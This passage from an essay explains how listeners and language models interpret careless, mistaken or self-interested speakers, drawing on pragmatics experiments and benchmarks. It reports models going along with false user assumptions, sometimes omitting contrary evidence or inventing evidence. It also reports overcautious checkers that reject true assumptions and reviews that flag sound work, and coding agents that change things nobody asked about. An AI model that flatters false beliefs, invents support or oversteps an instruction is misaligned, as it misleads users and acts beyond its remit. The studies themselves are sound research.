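Mayn and colleagues tested whether people adjust in this way by having 79 adults play the listener. In each trial, participants saw three objects and a message, and divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely the speaker was to mean each one. Eight of the 24 trials had the structure of the red-square game. Half of the participants believed the messages came from another adult, and the rest believed they came from a four-year-old at a local kindergarten.

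On the eight critical trials, participants gave the target (the square, in the example) an average of 70.8 points when they thought the speaker was an adult and 57.3 when they thought it was a child. Both groups gave an object nearly all the points when the message fitted only that object. Participants evidently trusted a four-year-old to pick a true word, and doubted only that the child had a reason for picking it over another true word.

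The child version of the story said that the children had been sending their messages to an alien, and a reviewer pointed out that participants might have been making allowances for the alien. Mayn and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 160 people, in which they replaced the alien with a photograph of a real four-year-old. The adult average was almost unchanged at 70.7, and the child average rose to 62.2, so the gap narrowed from 13.5 points to 8.5. They had also tried a version with neither alien nor photograph, which only said that the speaker was a child. It produced no clear effect, so knowing a fact about the speaker does not seem to be enough for people to use it.

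These averages combine listeners who considered the other word the speaker could have used with listeners who guessed between two matching objects. In the first experiment, 17 of the 40 people in the adult-speaker group explained their answer by referring to the other word, and 16 said they were guessing. In the child-speaker group, 6 of the 39 people referred to the other word and 23 said they were guessing. Those who considered the other word gave the target an average of 88.0 points when the speaker was an adult and 73.8 when the speaker was a child. So beliefs about the speaker affected both how many people drew the inference and how strongly they drew it. Solving the formula for the adult-speaker average of 70.8 would give a λ of just under 0.2, which would probably describe very few of the people in that group.

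The formula has no solution for the child speaker, because both averages are below 66.7 and no value of λ gives a probability that low.

### A speaker that picks words at random

The averages may be low because people have odd beliefs about four-year-olds. *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, by Mayn, Duff and colleagues, rules this out by specifying exactly how the speaker behaves. Participants read that a simple computer program picked any true message at random, and they practised choosing messages as it would, with feedback. They then interpreted the program's messages. For this speaker λ is 0 by construction, so the target should get two-thirds of the points.

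Almost nobody gave it two-thirds of their points. In each half of the experiment, at least 65% of the 79 people in the analysis split their points evenly between the two matching objects. Only one person was consistently close to two-thirds in the first half, and five were in the second.

Between the halves, 38 of the participants practised ticking all the messages that were true of each object on the screen, and they could not continue until they got this right. They kept ticking messages in the second half, without feedback, and were 95% accurate, so they knew that the triangle had two possible messages and the square only one. But their ratings came no closer to two-thirds than those of the untrained group. The main change was that people whose earlier answers had been erratic settled on 50–50.

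Someone who answers 50–50 is going by word meaning alone and has stopped considering what else the speaker might have said. This differs from setting λ to 0, which still favours the square. The Rational Speech Acts model can't represent a listener who judges the speaker correctly but fails to weigh the alternatives, because any listener in it that has a speaker model weighs them automatically. People seem to reason easily about a speaker's intentions but struggle to think about probabilities when there are no intentions behind the words. A few participants credited the program with a sensible reason for its choice, despite the instructions.

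The 50–50 answers could also be correct under a different assumption about the starting probabilities. The participants didn't know how the program had been assigned its objects, so they may have assumed that an object with two possible messages would come up twice as often as an object with one. The triangle would then start at 2/3 and the square at 1/3. Since the triangle produces "red" half the time and the square always does, the two would be equally likely after "red". Mayn and colleagues think it unlikely that most people made such a complicated assumption, but they would need to state the starting probabilities in a new experiment to rule it out.

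If the 50–50 answers are mistakes, they amount to under-interpretation. A listener who has to choose an object and always picks the square will be right two times in three with the random speaker, while one who tosses a coin will be right half the time. In her dissertation, Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, suggests describing people with a second mixture, this time of listeners. If μ is the weight on reasoning about the speaker, the probability of the square becomes

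μ · 2/(3 − λ) + (1 − μ) · 1/2

which covers the whole range from 1/2 to 1. The extra weight is useful for predicting what people will do, but an AI system that copied it would be discarding evidence. The system would have a better reason to go below 2/3 if it were unsure which words the speaker had available, because the square has no advantage at all if the speaker could have said "square".

People's stated opinion of a speaker can also differ from how they interpret that speaker. In another of Mayn's experiments, participants believed the messages came from ChatGPT. They rated its skill at this kind of communication very highly but interpreted its messages more literally than an adult's. Mayn suspects they doubted its cooperativeness rather than its ability.

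### What listeners do when they distrust a speaker's wording

The same discounting happens in ordinary language. "Pick up the tall cup" suggests that there is a shorter cup nearby, since "the cup" would otherwise be enough. Listeners look at the tall cup sooner when a short one is also present. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review the evidence that this depends on who is speaking. Grodner and Sedivy (2011) found the effect with an ordinary speaker, but no sign of it when they told listeners that the speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems. That speaker also called objects by the wrong names and added needless detail, so listeners could have been reacting to the label or the behaviour. Gardner and colleagues (2021) kept the behaviour without the label, and again could not detect the effect. Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) also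 found that behaviour alone could weaken the inference if listeners had enough exposure to it.

Listeners also make allowances for people speaking a second language. "Some people have noses with two nostrils" is true but strangely weak. Fairchild and Papafragou (2018) found that readers thought such sentences made more sense when they came from a non-native speaker. In another experiment with two speakers who had both moved from China, readers made this allowance only for the one with a strong accent, so they seem to have been judging command of the language rather than origin. Ip and Papafragou (2021) found that listeners assumed a native speaker who said too little had done so on purpose, and trusted that speaker less. The same sentence did less damage to the reputation of a speaker with limited proficiency.

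In all these cases, the listener draws a weaker conclusion from what the speaker did or didn't say, as a lower λ would predict. But distrust can also push a listener further from the literal words. Wu and Cai describe a 2017 experiment by Gibson and colleagues with sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". Listeners were more likely to assume that the speaker had dropped a "to" when the speaker had a foreign accent, and they were probably right. The same habit can also cause mistakes, as in an experiment by Lev-Ari (2015). Listeners clicked on pictures of a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, and then heard "click the ferry". In the local dialect, "ferry" sounds like "fairy". The screen showed both a ferry and a mermaid, which fitted the theme of the earlier pictures. Listeners were more likely to click on the mermaid when the speaker was non-native and had made some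 grammatical errors.

The mixture formula can't produce the mermaid example, because both of its speakers always say something true. λ represents doubt about whether the speaker chose a word for what it would imply. Doubt about whether it is the right word at all needs its own parameter. A system with only one general measure of a user's reliability may respond to the user's carelessness by ignoring more of what the user plainly said.

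A single number for how careful a speaker is also misses differences in speakers' habits. Schuster and Degen's *I know what you're probably going to say* shows that listeners adapt to how a particular person uses words for uncertainty, such as "might" and "probably". Two people can be equally careful and still mean different things by "probably". Listeners' expectations about errors can be just as specific. In a 2019 study by Caffarra and Martin, which Wu and Cai also review, Spanish listeners heard British speakers make grammatical errors in Spanish. The listeners' brain activity showed no sign of the usual repair response to gender errors, which English speakers often make, but the response still appeared, though later than usual, for errors in plurals, which they rarely make.

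### Learning from feedback

An interpreter often knows nothing about a speaker at first and has to work out λ from experience. Suppose that λ is the proportion of the time that a speaker takes care, and that the interpreter begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, for an average of 0.5. After each message it finds out which object the speaker meant. In the red-square game there are three possible results:

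| Object meant and word used | Probability of the word, given λ | New average for λ |
|---|---|---|
| Square, "red" | 1 | 0.50 |
| Triangle, "triangle" | (1 + λ)/2 | 0.56 |
| Triangle, "red" | (1 − λ)/2 | 0.33 |

One misleading message lowers the interpreter's estimate of λ about three times as much as one clear message raises it. A correct guess that "red" meant the square doesn't change the estimate, because the speaker had no other word for the square. The interpreter learns how carefully a speaker chooses words only from messages where the speaker had a choice. A record of successful guesses is therefore hard to interpret, since an assistant may have guessed a user's meaning correctly many times only because the user could hardly have put it any other way.

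Mayn tested how people adjust to speakers who choose their words carefully or at random. The analysis covered 97 people, who each played with a careful simulated speaker and a random one in turn. They received no description of either speaker, but after each trial they saw which object the speaker had meant. Each speaker sent 24 ambiguous messages, and in eight of its messages the random speaker meant an object other than the one pragmatic reasoning favours. Participants mostly kept choosing the favoured object with both speakers, but their confidence fell over time with the random speaker and rose with the careful one.

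Their confidence also rose after trials matching the first row of the table, but there was no evidence that it rose after those matching the second. They learned from how often they were right, not from the clear messages in which the speaker had shown care. This can still work, because in the long run a listener who always makes the pragmatic choice will be right two-thirds of the time with the random speaker and every time with the careful one. But learning this way ignores useful evidence, so the listener needs more trials to reach the same conclusion.

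About a quarter of the participants did not adapt. Some answered inconsistently, as if they had never worked out the inference. Others gave nearly the same response throughout, even though repeated feedback showed that they were sometimes wrong.

For the 72 who did adapt, Mayn fitted a version of the mixture model in which λ changes with experience. One of its settings is how much a listener carries over from the first speaker to the second. If this setting is β, the starting belief about the second speaker is

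β · (final belief about the first speaker) + (1 − β) · (original belief)

For 37 people, the best fit was a moderate initial belief that speakers are careful and a β of 0, meaning they started afresh with the second speaker. The others varied, and some carried over nearly everything. Giving each person their own settings predicted 76.0% of responses, compared with 71.8% when everyone had the most common settings. A company whose assistant serves many users also has to choose a β. If it is too high, one careless user will make the assistant doubt that the next one is careful, but if it is 0, the assistant never learns what its users are generally like.

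Most of these listeners adjusted their confidence but not their choices, which was the right response when the game gave them nothing else to do. *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, a short report by Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues on an experiment with the same design, suggests that in a real conversation lower confidence could lead listeners to ask for clarification.

### Pia and Lisa

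*Build What I Mean*, a block-building benchmark by Bila and colleagues, tests whether language models take that further step. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number. When the speaker is Lisa, a model that assumes the missing detail matches the last structure is right for only four of those 12. Bila and colleagues included those four so that Lisa would seem careless rather than deliberately uncooperative. After every instruction, the model sees the structure the speaker wanted.

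In the first of two experiments, models could not ask questions and rated their certainty about each structure from 1 to 4. Each model completed 30 sessions with both speakers. In the second, models could ask one question per instruction, with 5 points deducted for asking, and gained or lost 10 points on each structure. The points in the last row of the table can be calculated from these rules and the other figures.

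| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty on Pia's incomplete instructions | 3.35 | 3.36 | 2.92 |
| Certainty on Lisa's incomplete instructions | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Made the inference with Pia | 92.4% | 98% | 88.8% |
| Made the inference with Lisa, when feedback suggested it would probably fail | 92.4% | 79% | 70% |
| Questions to Pia, out of 20 instructions | 8.50 | 0.25 | 11.75 |
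| Questions to Lisa, out of 20 instructions | 9.50 | 0.00 | 12.00 |
| Correct structures in the second experiment | 89.4% | 73.1% | 85.6% |
| Approximate points per session | 225 | 184 | 166 |

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with newer models. These three models were also a favourable selection, because Bila and colleagues chose ones whose certainty dropped when an instruction was incomplete. They left out Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Grok-4.1 because those two gave top ratings either way.

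The models followed what Lisa said plainly, even though she left details out of other instructions. On complete instructions, each model built more than 95% of structures correctly and gave average ratings above 3.85 for both speakers.

Claude made the inference for Lisa as often as for Pia, which may have been the best choice available even though it looks like the worst result in the table. Lisa's missing colour matches the last structure one time in three. If the remaining chance is spread evenly over four other colours, each has only a one in six chance. A builder that can't ask should therefore still go with the inference, as the people in Mayn's experiment did. GPT and Gemini often guessed something else, which probably made them less accurate. But Claude remained too certain. Its average rating for Lisa was only 0.1 lower than for Pia, even though the inference failed two times out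 of three.

GPT's certainty followed the speakers most closely, falling with Lisa and recovering quickly with Pia. Gemini's certainty also fell with Lisa, but it did not fully recover when Pia came second, as a high β would predict.

None of the models used this information well when they could ask questions. GPT had shown the largest drop in certainty with Lisa, but it asked her nothing, and Gemini asked her hardly more than it asked Pia. Claude asked Lisa one more question than Pia on average, but that is weak evidence because the three models asked 168 questions in total, which implies only about four sessions per model.

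Ranking the models by accuracy alone is misleading. Gemini built many more structures correctly than GPT, but lost so many points by asking questions that it scored lower overall. Gemini also got about one structure in seven wrong even after asking for nearly every missing detail, so its accuracy partly reflects building mistakes. A flawless builder would average 240 points by never asking and 280 by always asking. It could do better by filling in each speaker's omissions until a guess fails, then asking that speaker about every later omission. This simple rule would average about 327 points, close to the 340 available to a builder that knew from the start which speaker was careful. The rule works so well because Pia never slips. With real people, one slip would be too little evidence to stop filling in a speaker's omissions, and changing λ gradually would be safer.

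### Why lower certainty did not lead to more questions

The experiments' design may explain part of the gap between noticing and acting. The certainty ratings and the questions come from separate conversations, and only the first experiment asked the models to assess themselves after each instruction. Without that prompt, a model may never have formed the judgement it failed to act on. A model that asks about everything also never sees one of its inferences fail. The only way Gemini could have learned that Pia was reliable was by noticing that all her answers matched what it would have built anyway.

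A drop in certainty also doesn't have to change what a model does. With these stakes, a question is worth asking only when the inference is less than 75% likely to be right, so a drop from 95% to 80% should make no difference. Nobody knows what probability a rating of 2.75 out of 4 corresponds to, but the true probability for Lisa was 33%, far below the point where GPT should have started asking.

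In a pilot with no penalty for asking questions, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. Together with the main results, this suggests that whether they asked depended on the penalty and on a general policy about missing details, and hardly at all on who was speaking.

Bila and colleagues compare the models with people who had followed the same instructions in an earlier study. Half of them (40 people) typed at least one question. Those who did asked about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, or roughly 7.4 and 5.5 questions per person. People distinguished between the speakers better than the models did, though not sharply. The comparison is loose because nobody answered the people's questions or deducted points for them, and the other half of the participants asked nothing.

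The models' own explanations suggest a further cause. When each model compared the two speakers at the end of a session, all three said that Pia was easier to follow because Lisa left out more information. In fact, both speakers had left out 12 details. Gemini, for example, called Pia's instructions "more complete". A model that thinks the speakers differ in how much they leave out has no reason to treat one omission differently from another, so it will ask about all of them or none of them, whoever is speaking. To save its questions for Lisa, it would have had to notice that Pia's omissions could be filled in from context and that most of Lisa's could not.

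## Allowing for a speaker who is mistaken or has other aims

A speaker who chooses words carefully can still be mistaken or have aims other than informing the listener. The mixing weight λ doesn't account for either possibility, because both speakers in the mixture know which object they mean and want the listener to find it. Standard models therefore assume both that the speaker knows the relevant facts and that the speaker wants the listener to be correctly informed. Either assumption can fail without the other. For example, a mechanic may honestly give a wrong diagnosis, and a car dealer may know about a fault but choose not to mention it.

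In simple experiments, people allow for speakers who are mistaken or have other aims. Language models do so less reliably. Many accept false assumptions in users' questions, and the usual remedies make them reject true ones too.

### What the speaker has seen

In the cookie example, "some" suggested "not all" only because the speaker was in a position to say "all". Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, extended the Rational Speech Acts model to cover speakers who aren't. Suppose that someone has opened one, two or all of three letters and says that some of the letters have checks inside. The listener knows how many letters the speaker has opened, a, but not what the speaker found, o. To work out how likely the speaker is to say u when the true state is s, the listener averages over everything the speaker might have found:

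S(u | s, a) = Σₒ S(u | o, a) · P(o | s, a)

The speaker favours the message they expect to be most informative, given what they found. A message that might be false has an expected value of minus infinity, so the speaker never uses it. The table shows this for a speaker with α = 1 who can say "none", "some" or "all".

| Letters opened | Chance of "some" if all three hold checks | Chance of "some" if two hold checks | Effect of "some" on the odds of three checks against two |
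|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | Falls to a quarter |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | Rises by half |

In the last row, "some" is evidence for three checks. If only two letters held checks, the speaker might have opened the empty one and been unable to say "some".

Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested the model on 50 people, who read short stories. In one, Laura has three letters, and her letters almost always have checks inside. Depending on the version, she says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three letters, and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks. They bet less on three checks than on two when Laura had looked at all three letters, but not when she had looked at only one or two.

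Another 50 people read versions with numbers. When Laura had looked at two letters and said that one had a check inside, participants bet more on one check than on three, but not more on one than on two. This makes sense, because the unopened letter could hold a second check. Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average bets.

These results leave out participants who didn't accept that Laura was ignorant. Even when she had looked at only two letters, people bet an average of $35 that she knew the exact number. When Goodman and Stuhlmüller included everyone and used each person's own estimate of what Laura knew, the correlation was still 0.95. An interpreter therefore needs to estimate what the speaker knows, which may differ from what the speaker reports having checked. If a developer says that "some of the tests are failing", an agent has to think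 the developer ran them all before it can conclude that others pass. A speaker's ignorance can also explain why an instruction leaves something out.

### Speakers who don't know they are wrong

Laura knows which letters she hasn't opened, and she says nothing false. Someone who has misdiagnosed a fault gives no such warning. Suppose that a website keeps crashing and that four causes are equally likely: the database, the cache, the network and the disk. A user tells an agent, "The database is causing the crashes, so restart it." If users name the true cause with probability q, and otherwise pick at random among all four, the named cause is right with probability

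q + (1 − q)/4

because a random pick is right one time in four. This comes to 0.925 when q is 0.9 and 0.55 when q is 0.4. Each of the other causes has a probability of 0.025 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

With the earlier payoffs of 1 for a correct action, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for holding off, the agent should act on the diagnosis only if q is above about 0.73. The agent is unsure about the website, so it has to inspect the site or ask what led the user to the diagnosis. Asking "Do you mean the database?" wouldn't help, because the user does mean the database.

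The amount of evidence needed to outweigh the user's word depends on q. When q is 0.9, a user is 37 times as likely to name the database if the database is at fault as if the disk is. When q is 0.4, the ratio is less than 4. If the agent then finds a log entry that is ten times as likely with a disk fault as with a database fault, it should still favour the database when the user's q is 0.9, but favour the disk when it is 0.4. If a second user with a q of 0.4 independently agrees with the first that the database is at fault, the probability that they are right rises from 55% to 82%. If the second user is only repeating the first, it stays at 55%.

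For decades, researchers have considered working out what a speaker believes before deciding whether to believe it too. *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature* (1998) describes a dialogue system, ViewGen, that adopts a speaker's belief only if it has no contrary evidence and the speaker is a reliable source. *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, from the same year, uses definitions of lies and mistakes to rule them out before looking for an implied meaning. Using q replaces ViewGen's yes-or-no test of reliability with a degree of reliability.

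Either approach requires the interpreter to represent a belief it thinks is false. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an evaluation in which even advanced models often failed to acknowledge that a person could hold a false belief.

### Three directors with partial views

Instructions can also be wrong because each speaker sees only part of the task. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies this with language models in a simulated building game. Three directors each see one side of a hidden Lego structure. A builder sees none of these views, but only the builder can place or remove blocks. On each turn, the builder receives an instruction from each director and chooses one to follow. All four have the same goal, so the difficulty comes from knowledge and communication, not motives.

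VanderHoeven and colleagues told some builders to take every message at face value and disregard the director's intent. They told others to consider which director had been most informative, and whether anything was false, irrelevant or unclear. Some builders also had a tool that estimated how much closer to completion each instruction would bring the structure. The table shows the progress towards completion, in percentage points, that a GPT-4.1-mini builder made in 20 turns, averaged over 40 games.

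| Builder's prompt | GPT-4.1-mini directors, with tool | GPT-4.1-mini directors, no tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, with tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Literal | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

Only one of the eight comparisons with the standard prompt, the rise from 5.8 to 8.7 points, came close to statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05). If prompting had no effect, eight independent comparisons would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. The evidence that pragmatic prompting helps is therefore weak, and there is no sign that it helps without the tool.

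The tool made a clearer difference, especially with GPT-4.1-mini directors. VanderHoeven and colleagues believe it helps the builder reason about what the directors mean. But it also gives the builder an estimate of progress towards a hidden structure, which a builder outside a simulator wouldn't have.

Hidden knowledge explains only part of the poor performance. Even when all four models could see every view, GPT-4.1-mini teams advanced by only 10.1 points. A single GPT-4.1-mini builder that had every view and a list of suggested moves based on the real target advanced by 62.4 points and nearly finished. Much of the loss seems to come from passing instructions between models.

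VanderHoeven and colleagues also predicted which failures would follow from breaches of each of Grice's maxims. If an instruction is false (Quality) or concerns something already settled (Relation), no valid move corresponds to it, so the move should fail. If it gives too much or too little information (Quantity) or is ambiguous (Manner), a valid move exists but is harder to identify, so the builder should make a legal move that is wrong. The results supported the first half of this better than the second:

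- **Quality:** Moves succeeded more often when the director correctly described the block, its size and its layer.
- **Relation:** Moves failed more often when the builder followed a director whose side of the structure was already complete.
- **Quantity:** Longer messages from one director model tended to cause more failures with the older builder. Across all directors, though, the correlation was tiny and ran the other way.
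- **Manner:** Giving two instructions in one turn made no significant difference.

A stronger builder did not solve the problem of false instructions. With GPT-4.1-mini as the builder, 23% of turns ended in a failed move or a request for clarification, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4-mini. But the share of moves in the highest band for correctness barely changed, from 24.7% to 25.8%. The newer model more often found something it could do with an instruction, but its moves were hardly any more likely to be what the structure needed. This can make mistakes harder to notice, because a failed move at least shows that something is wrong.

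### False assumptions in questions

Questions can contain mistakes too. Someone whose mother has advanced lymphoma might have heard, wrongly, that treatment is useless at that stage, and ask how to keep her comfortable. In pragmatics, going along with such an assumption without comment is called accommodation. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses this idea to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. For *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three cancer physicians reviewed models' answers to questions drawn from real patients. The answers were generally accurate, but the models often failed to recognise or address false assumptions in the questions.

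Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how often models challenge false claims in a user's query, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They presented each claim at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. They tested six models from 2025, each with more and less reasoning before the answer. Extra reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still left between 26% and 42% of false claims unchallenged. At the greatest strength, they left between 37% and 70% unchallenged.

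The models agreed with a claim more often when the query assumed it more firmly, whether or not the claim was true. Every claim appeared at all five strengths, so a query's confidence was no evidence that its claim was true. Trusting a confident speaker can be sensible in settings where people tend to be confident about what they know. The two strongest versions also changed the task by asking for writing that supported the claim. A model may have taken agreement to be part of the request, which would be a mistake about the user's aims rather than the user's knowledge.

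Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 43%, it left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it invented evidence. As with Lisa's careless instructions in the block game, the model did not always act on a problem it had noticed.

### Too much suspicion

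One remedy is to make the model list a question's assumptions and check each one before answering. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested several methods of this kind on questions with true assumptions as well as false ones. Methods that caught more false assumptions also tended to reject more true ones.

Most of the problems came from the fact-checking step. On simple factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 94% of false assumptions but accepted only 76% of true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of false assumptions but accepted only 31% of true ones. Smaller models often did worse.

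These error rates matter a lot when false assumptions are uncommon. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions from users and found a false assumption in about 13. If each question rests on a single assumption, a checker with Gemini's accuracy on simple questions would catch 12 of the 13 false assumptions but also reject 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its objections would be wrong. With Gemini's accuracy on cancer questions, it would catch 12 false assumptions and reject 60 true ones.

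Whether the checker is worth using depends on how serious each error is. On simple questions, it is better than never objecting only if missing a false assumption is at least 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a true one. On cancer questions, missing one must be at least 4.8 times as bad. Wang and colleagues weighted both errors equally, and by that measure answering directly was the best method. But missing a false assumption about cancer treatment could easily be five times as harmful as making an unnecessary correction, and patients may make more false assumptions than users in general.

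According to Wang and colleagues, the checkers tend to reject any assumption they can't verify, which gives the user's word no weight. If 87% of questions contain no false assumption, an assumption deserves considerable trust before the checker looks anything up, and failing to find support in a few passages is only weak evidence against it.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar drawback in *Cancer-Myth* when they prompted models to look for false assumptions. The models reported false assumptions in 41% of the questions that had none, and their scores on other medical tests fell by 10%.

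Some models are too suspicious even without such a remedy. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked models to review excerpts from the methods sections of research papers. The models almost never gave false reassurance, even when the user claimed authority or expressed confidence, but they often recommended changes to excerpts that were sound. Asking for a review may suggest that there is a flaw to find, just as asking for a supporting article suggests that the user wants agreement. Different products also gave different verdicts on the same excerpt, so a recommendation to revise is not good evidence of a flaw.

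### Speakers who want to persuade

The Rational Speech Acts model doesn't require a cooperative speaker, but *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) notes that work in this tradition puts little emphasis on uncooperative ones. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, added a second goal to the speaker's choice of message:

U(u) = ln L₀(w | u) + β · ln L₀(w* | u)

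Here w is the truth, w* is what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and β is how much the speaker cares about persuading. When β is 0, the model describes the ordinary informative speaker. As β grows, the speaker increasingly picks whichever true message best supports their case.

A listener who allows for the possibility that a speaker is trying to persuade them can take a weak argument as evidence against the conclusion it supports. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may conclude that no stronger evidence exists and that the defendant is probably innocent.

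Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game in which a judge decides whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is more than 5 inches. One contestant, who wins if the judge says yes, reveals a single 6-inch stick. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four should average 5 inches, so the expected average of all five is 5.2 inches. If the contestant picked the longest stick, the other four are all shorter than 6 inches. Assuming that every length is equally likely, they should average 3.5 inches, and the expected average of all five falls to 4.0. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, one shorter than about 7.7 inches is evidence that the average is not more than 5 inches.

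The 723 participants first predicted which stick from an example set each contestant would show, and then acted as the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing weak evidence, these participants averaged 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral and lower numbers went against the side that had presented the evidence. The other third averaged 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, models that ignore the speaker's motives don't predict any link between what participants expected and how they judged.

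A suspicious listener can also over-interpret. If the contestant picked a stick at random, a judge who assumes the contestant is partisan will expect an average of 4.0 when the correct figure is 5.2. The judge has read meaning into the absence of a longer stick. An assistant could make the same mistake with a colleague's brief recommendation by assuming that anyone with a better argument would have used it.

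A persuasive speaker may also anticipate the listener's reasoning. Barnett and colleagues point out that a contestant could hold back the strongest evidence to appear neutral. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how well language models guard against misleading advice, cites research in which people did not notice when speakers exploited their inferences in this way.

An assistant meets persuasive speakers mostly in the material it reads for a user, such as sales pages and reviews. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models discount such sources appropriately. In the benchmark they used, a speaker weighs the listener's reward, R_L, against their own, R_S:

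b · R_L + (1 − b) · R_S

The weight b is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). Wu and colleagues gave models short scenarios in which a stranger, a neighbour, a friend or a lover recommended something and stood to earn between nothing and $1,000 from it. They compared each model's opinion of the recommended option with the benchmark's prediction, based on that model's own ratings of trust and incentives. For four large models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average correlations were between 0.79 and 0.91.

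With 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlations for the three models tested fell below 0.2. This may be partly because all the segments were paid advertisements, so their incentives probably varied less than those in the scenarios. But prompting the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in every condition, in one case from about 0 to 0.31, so they evidently had some relevant knowledge that they weren't using. The models generally did worse on the segments with the longest transcripts than on those with the shortest, which suggests that other details were distracting them.

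Models can also be more charitable than people. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that language models rated a whistleblower higher than people did on duty and concern for others, and lower on self-interest and intent to harm. People's ratings aren't necessarily correct, and a model could also err by seeing hostile intent in a harmless request. The difference was hard to remove with a single adjustment. When Wu and Shi shifted the models' internal representations towards malevolent motives, the ratings for self-interest and intent to harm reached the human level, but the rating for duty came down only after the other ratings had overshot it.

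## Interpreting what an instruction leaves out

A user tells an agent, "Clear the logs on server A." There is also a server B, which the user didn't mention. They may have left it out on purpose, forgotten to include it, or not known it exists. The wording is the same in each case, but what the user wants done about B can differ.

Coding agents in 2026 make two opposite errors when an instruction leaves something out. They skip work that users need but didn't know to ask for, and they change things users never mentioned. Most tests measure only one of these errors.

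### Exclusion, ignorance or a slip

Suppose the agent thinks, before the instruction arrives, that the user is equally likely to want only A cleared or both servers cleared. A user who doesn't know about B counts as wanting both cleared if they would want that if they knew. Let k be the chance that the user knows about B, and let ε be the chance that a user who knows about B and wants both cleared forgets to mention B.

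A user who wants only A cleared gives this instruction whether or not they know about B. A user who wants both cleared gives it if they don't know about B, which has probability 1 − k, or if they know and forget, which has probability kε. By Bayes' rule,

P(only A | instruction) = 1 / (1 + (1 − k) + kε) = 1 / (2 − k + kε)

| Chance the user knows about B (k) | Chance of forgetting it (ε) | Probability they want only A cleared |
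|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 0 | any | 0.5 |

In the top row, the omission can only be deliberate. A one-in-ten chance that the user forgot lowers the probability only to 91%, but an even chance that the user has never heard of B lowers it to 65%. If the user has definitely never heard of B, the agent learns nothing from their silence, and the probability stays at its starting value.

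The 65% is easy to misread because it combines a 32% chance that the user knew about B and excluded it with a 32% chance that they didn't know about B but would have left it alone anyway. The remaining cases are a 32% chance that they didn't know about B and would have wanted it cleared, and a 3% chance that they forgot. An agent that told this user "You asked me to leave B alone" would be right about one time in three.

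None of the explanations is a reason to clear B. With an even prior, the probability that the user wants B cleared is at most 1/2, whatever the values of k and ε. Ignorance and forgetfulness weaken the evidence against clearing B, but evidence for clearing it has to come from elsewhere. Suppose both disks are nearly full, which raises the prior probability that the user wants both cleared to 95%. The odds that the user wants both cleared, rather than only A, are then 19 · (1 − k + kε). If ε is 0.1, the probability is 91% for a user with an even chance of knowing about B, but only 66% for a user who certainly knows about it.

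With the earlier payoffs, the agent must be more than 80% confident to clear B, so it should clear B for the user who may not know about it and leave B alone for the user who does. But if wrongly deleting the logs loses 20 points instead of 4, the agent must be more than 95% confident and should leave B alone in both cases.

An agent can often estimate k from context. A user who set up server B last week knows about it, while someone who joined the team yesterday may not. The chance of a slip probably depends on the instruction. Someone who lists eleven servers out of twelve is more likely to have left one out by accident than someone who names one out of two.

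The formula also assumes that a user who wants only A cleared has no clearer way to say so, but they could say "only server A" or "leave B alone". If half of the users who know about B and want it left alone would add something like this, the plain instruction is weaker evidence that the user wants B left alone. With k at 1 and ε at 0.1, the probability that the user wants only A cleared falls from 91% to 83%. The agent's estimate therefore depends on what it believes the user could have said, and that belief can also be wrong.

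### When the agent has the wrong list of alternatives

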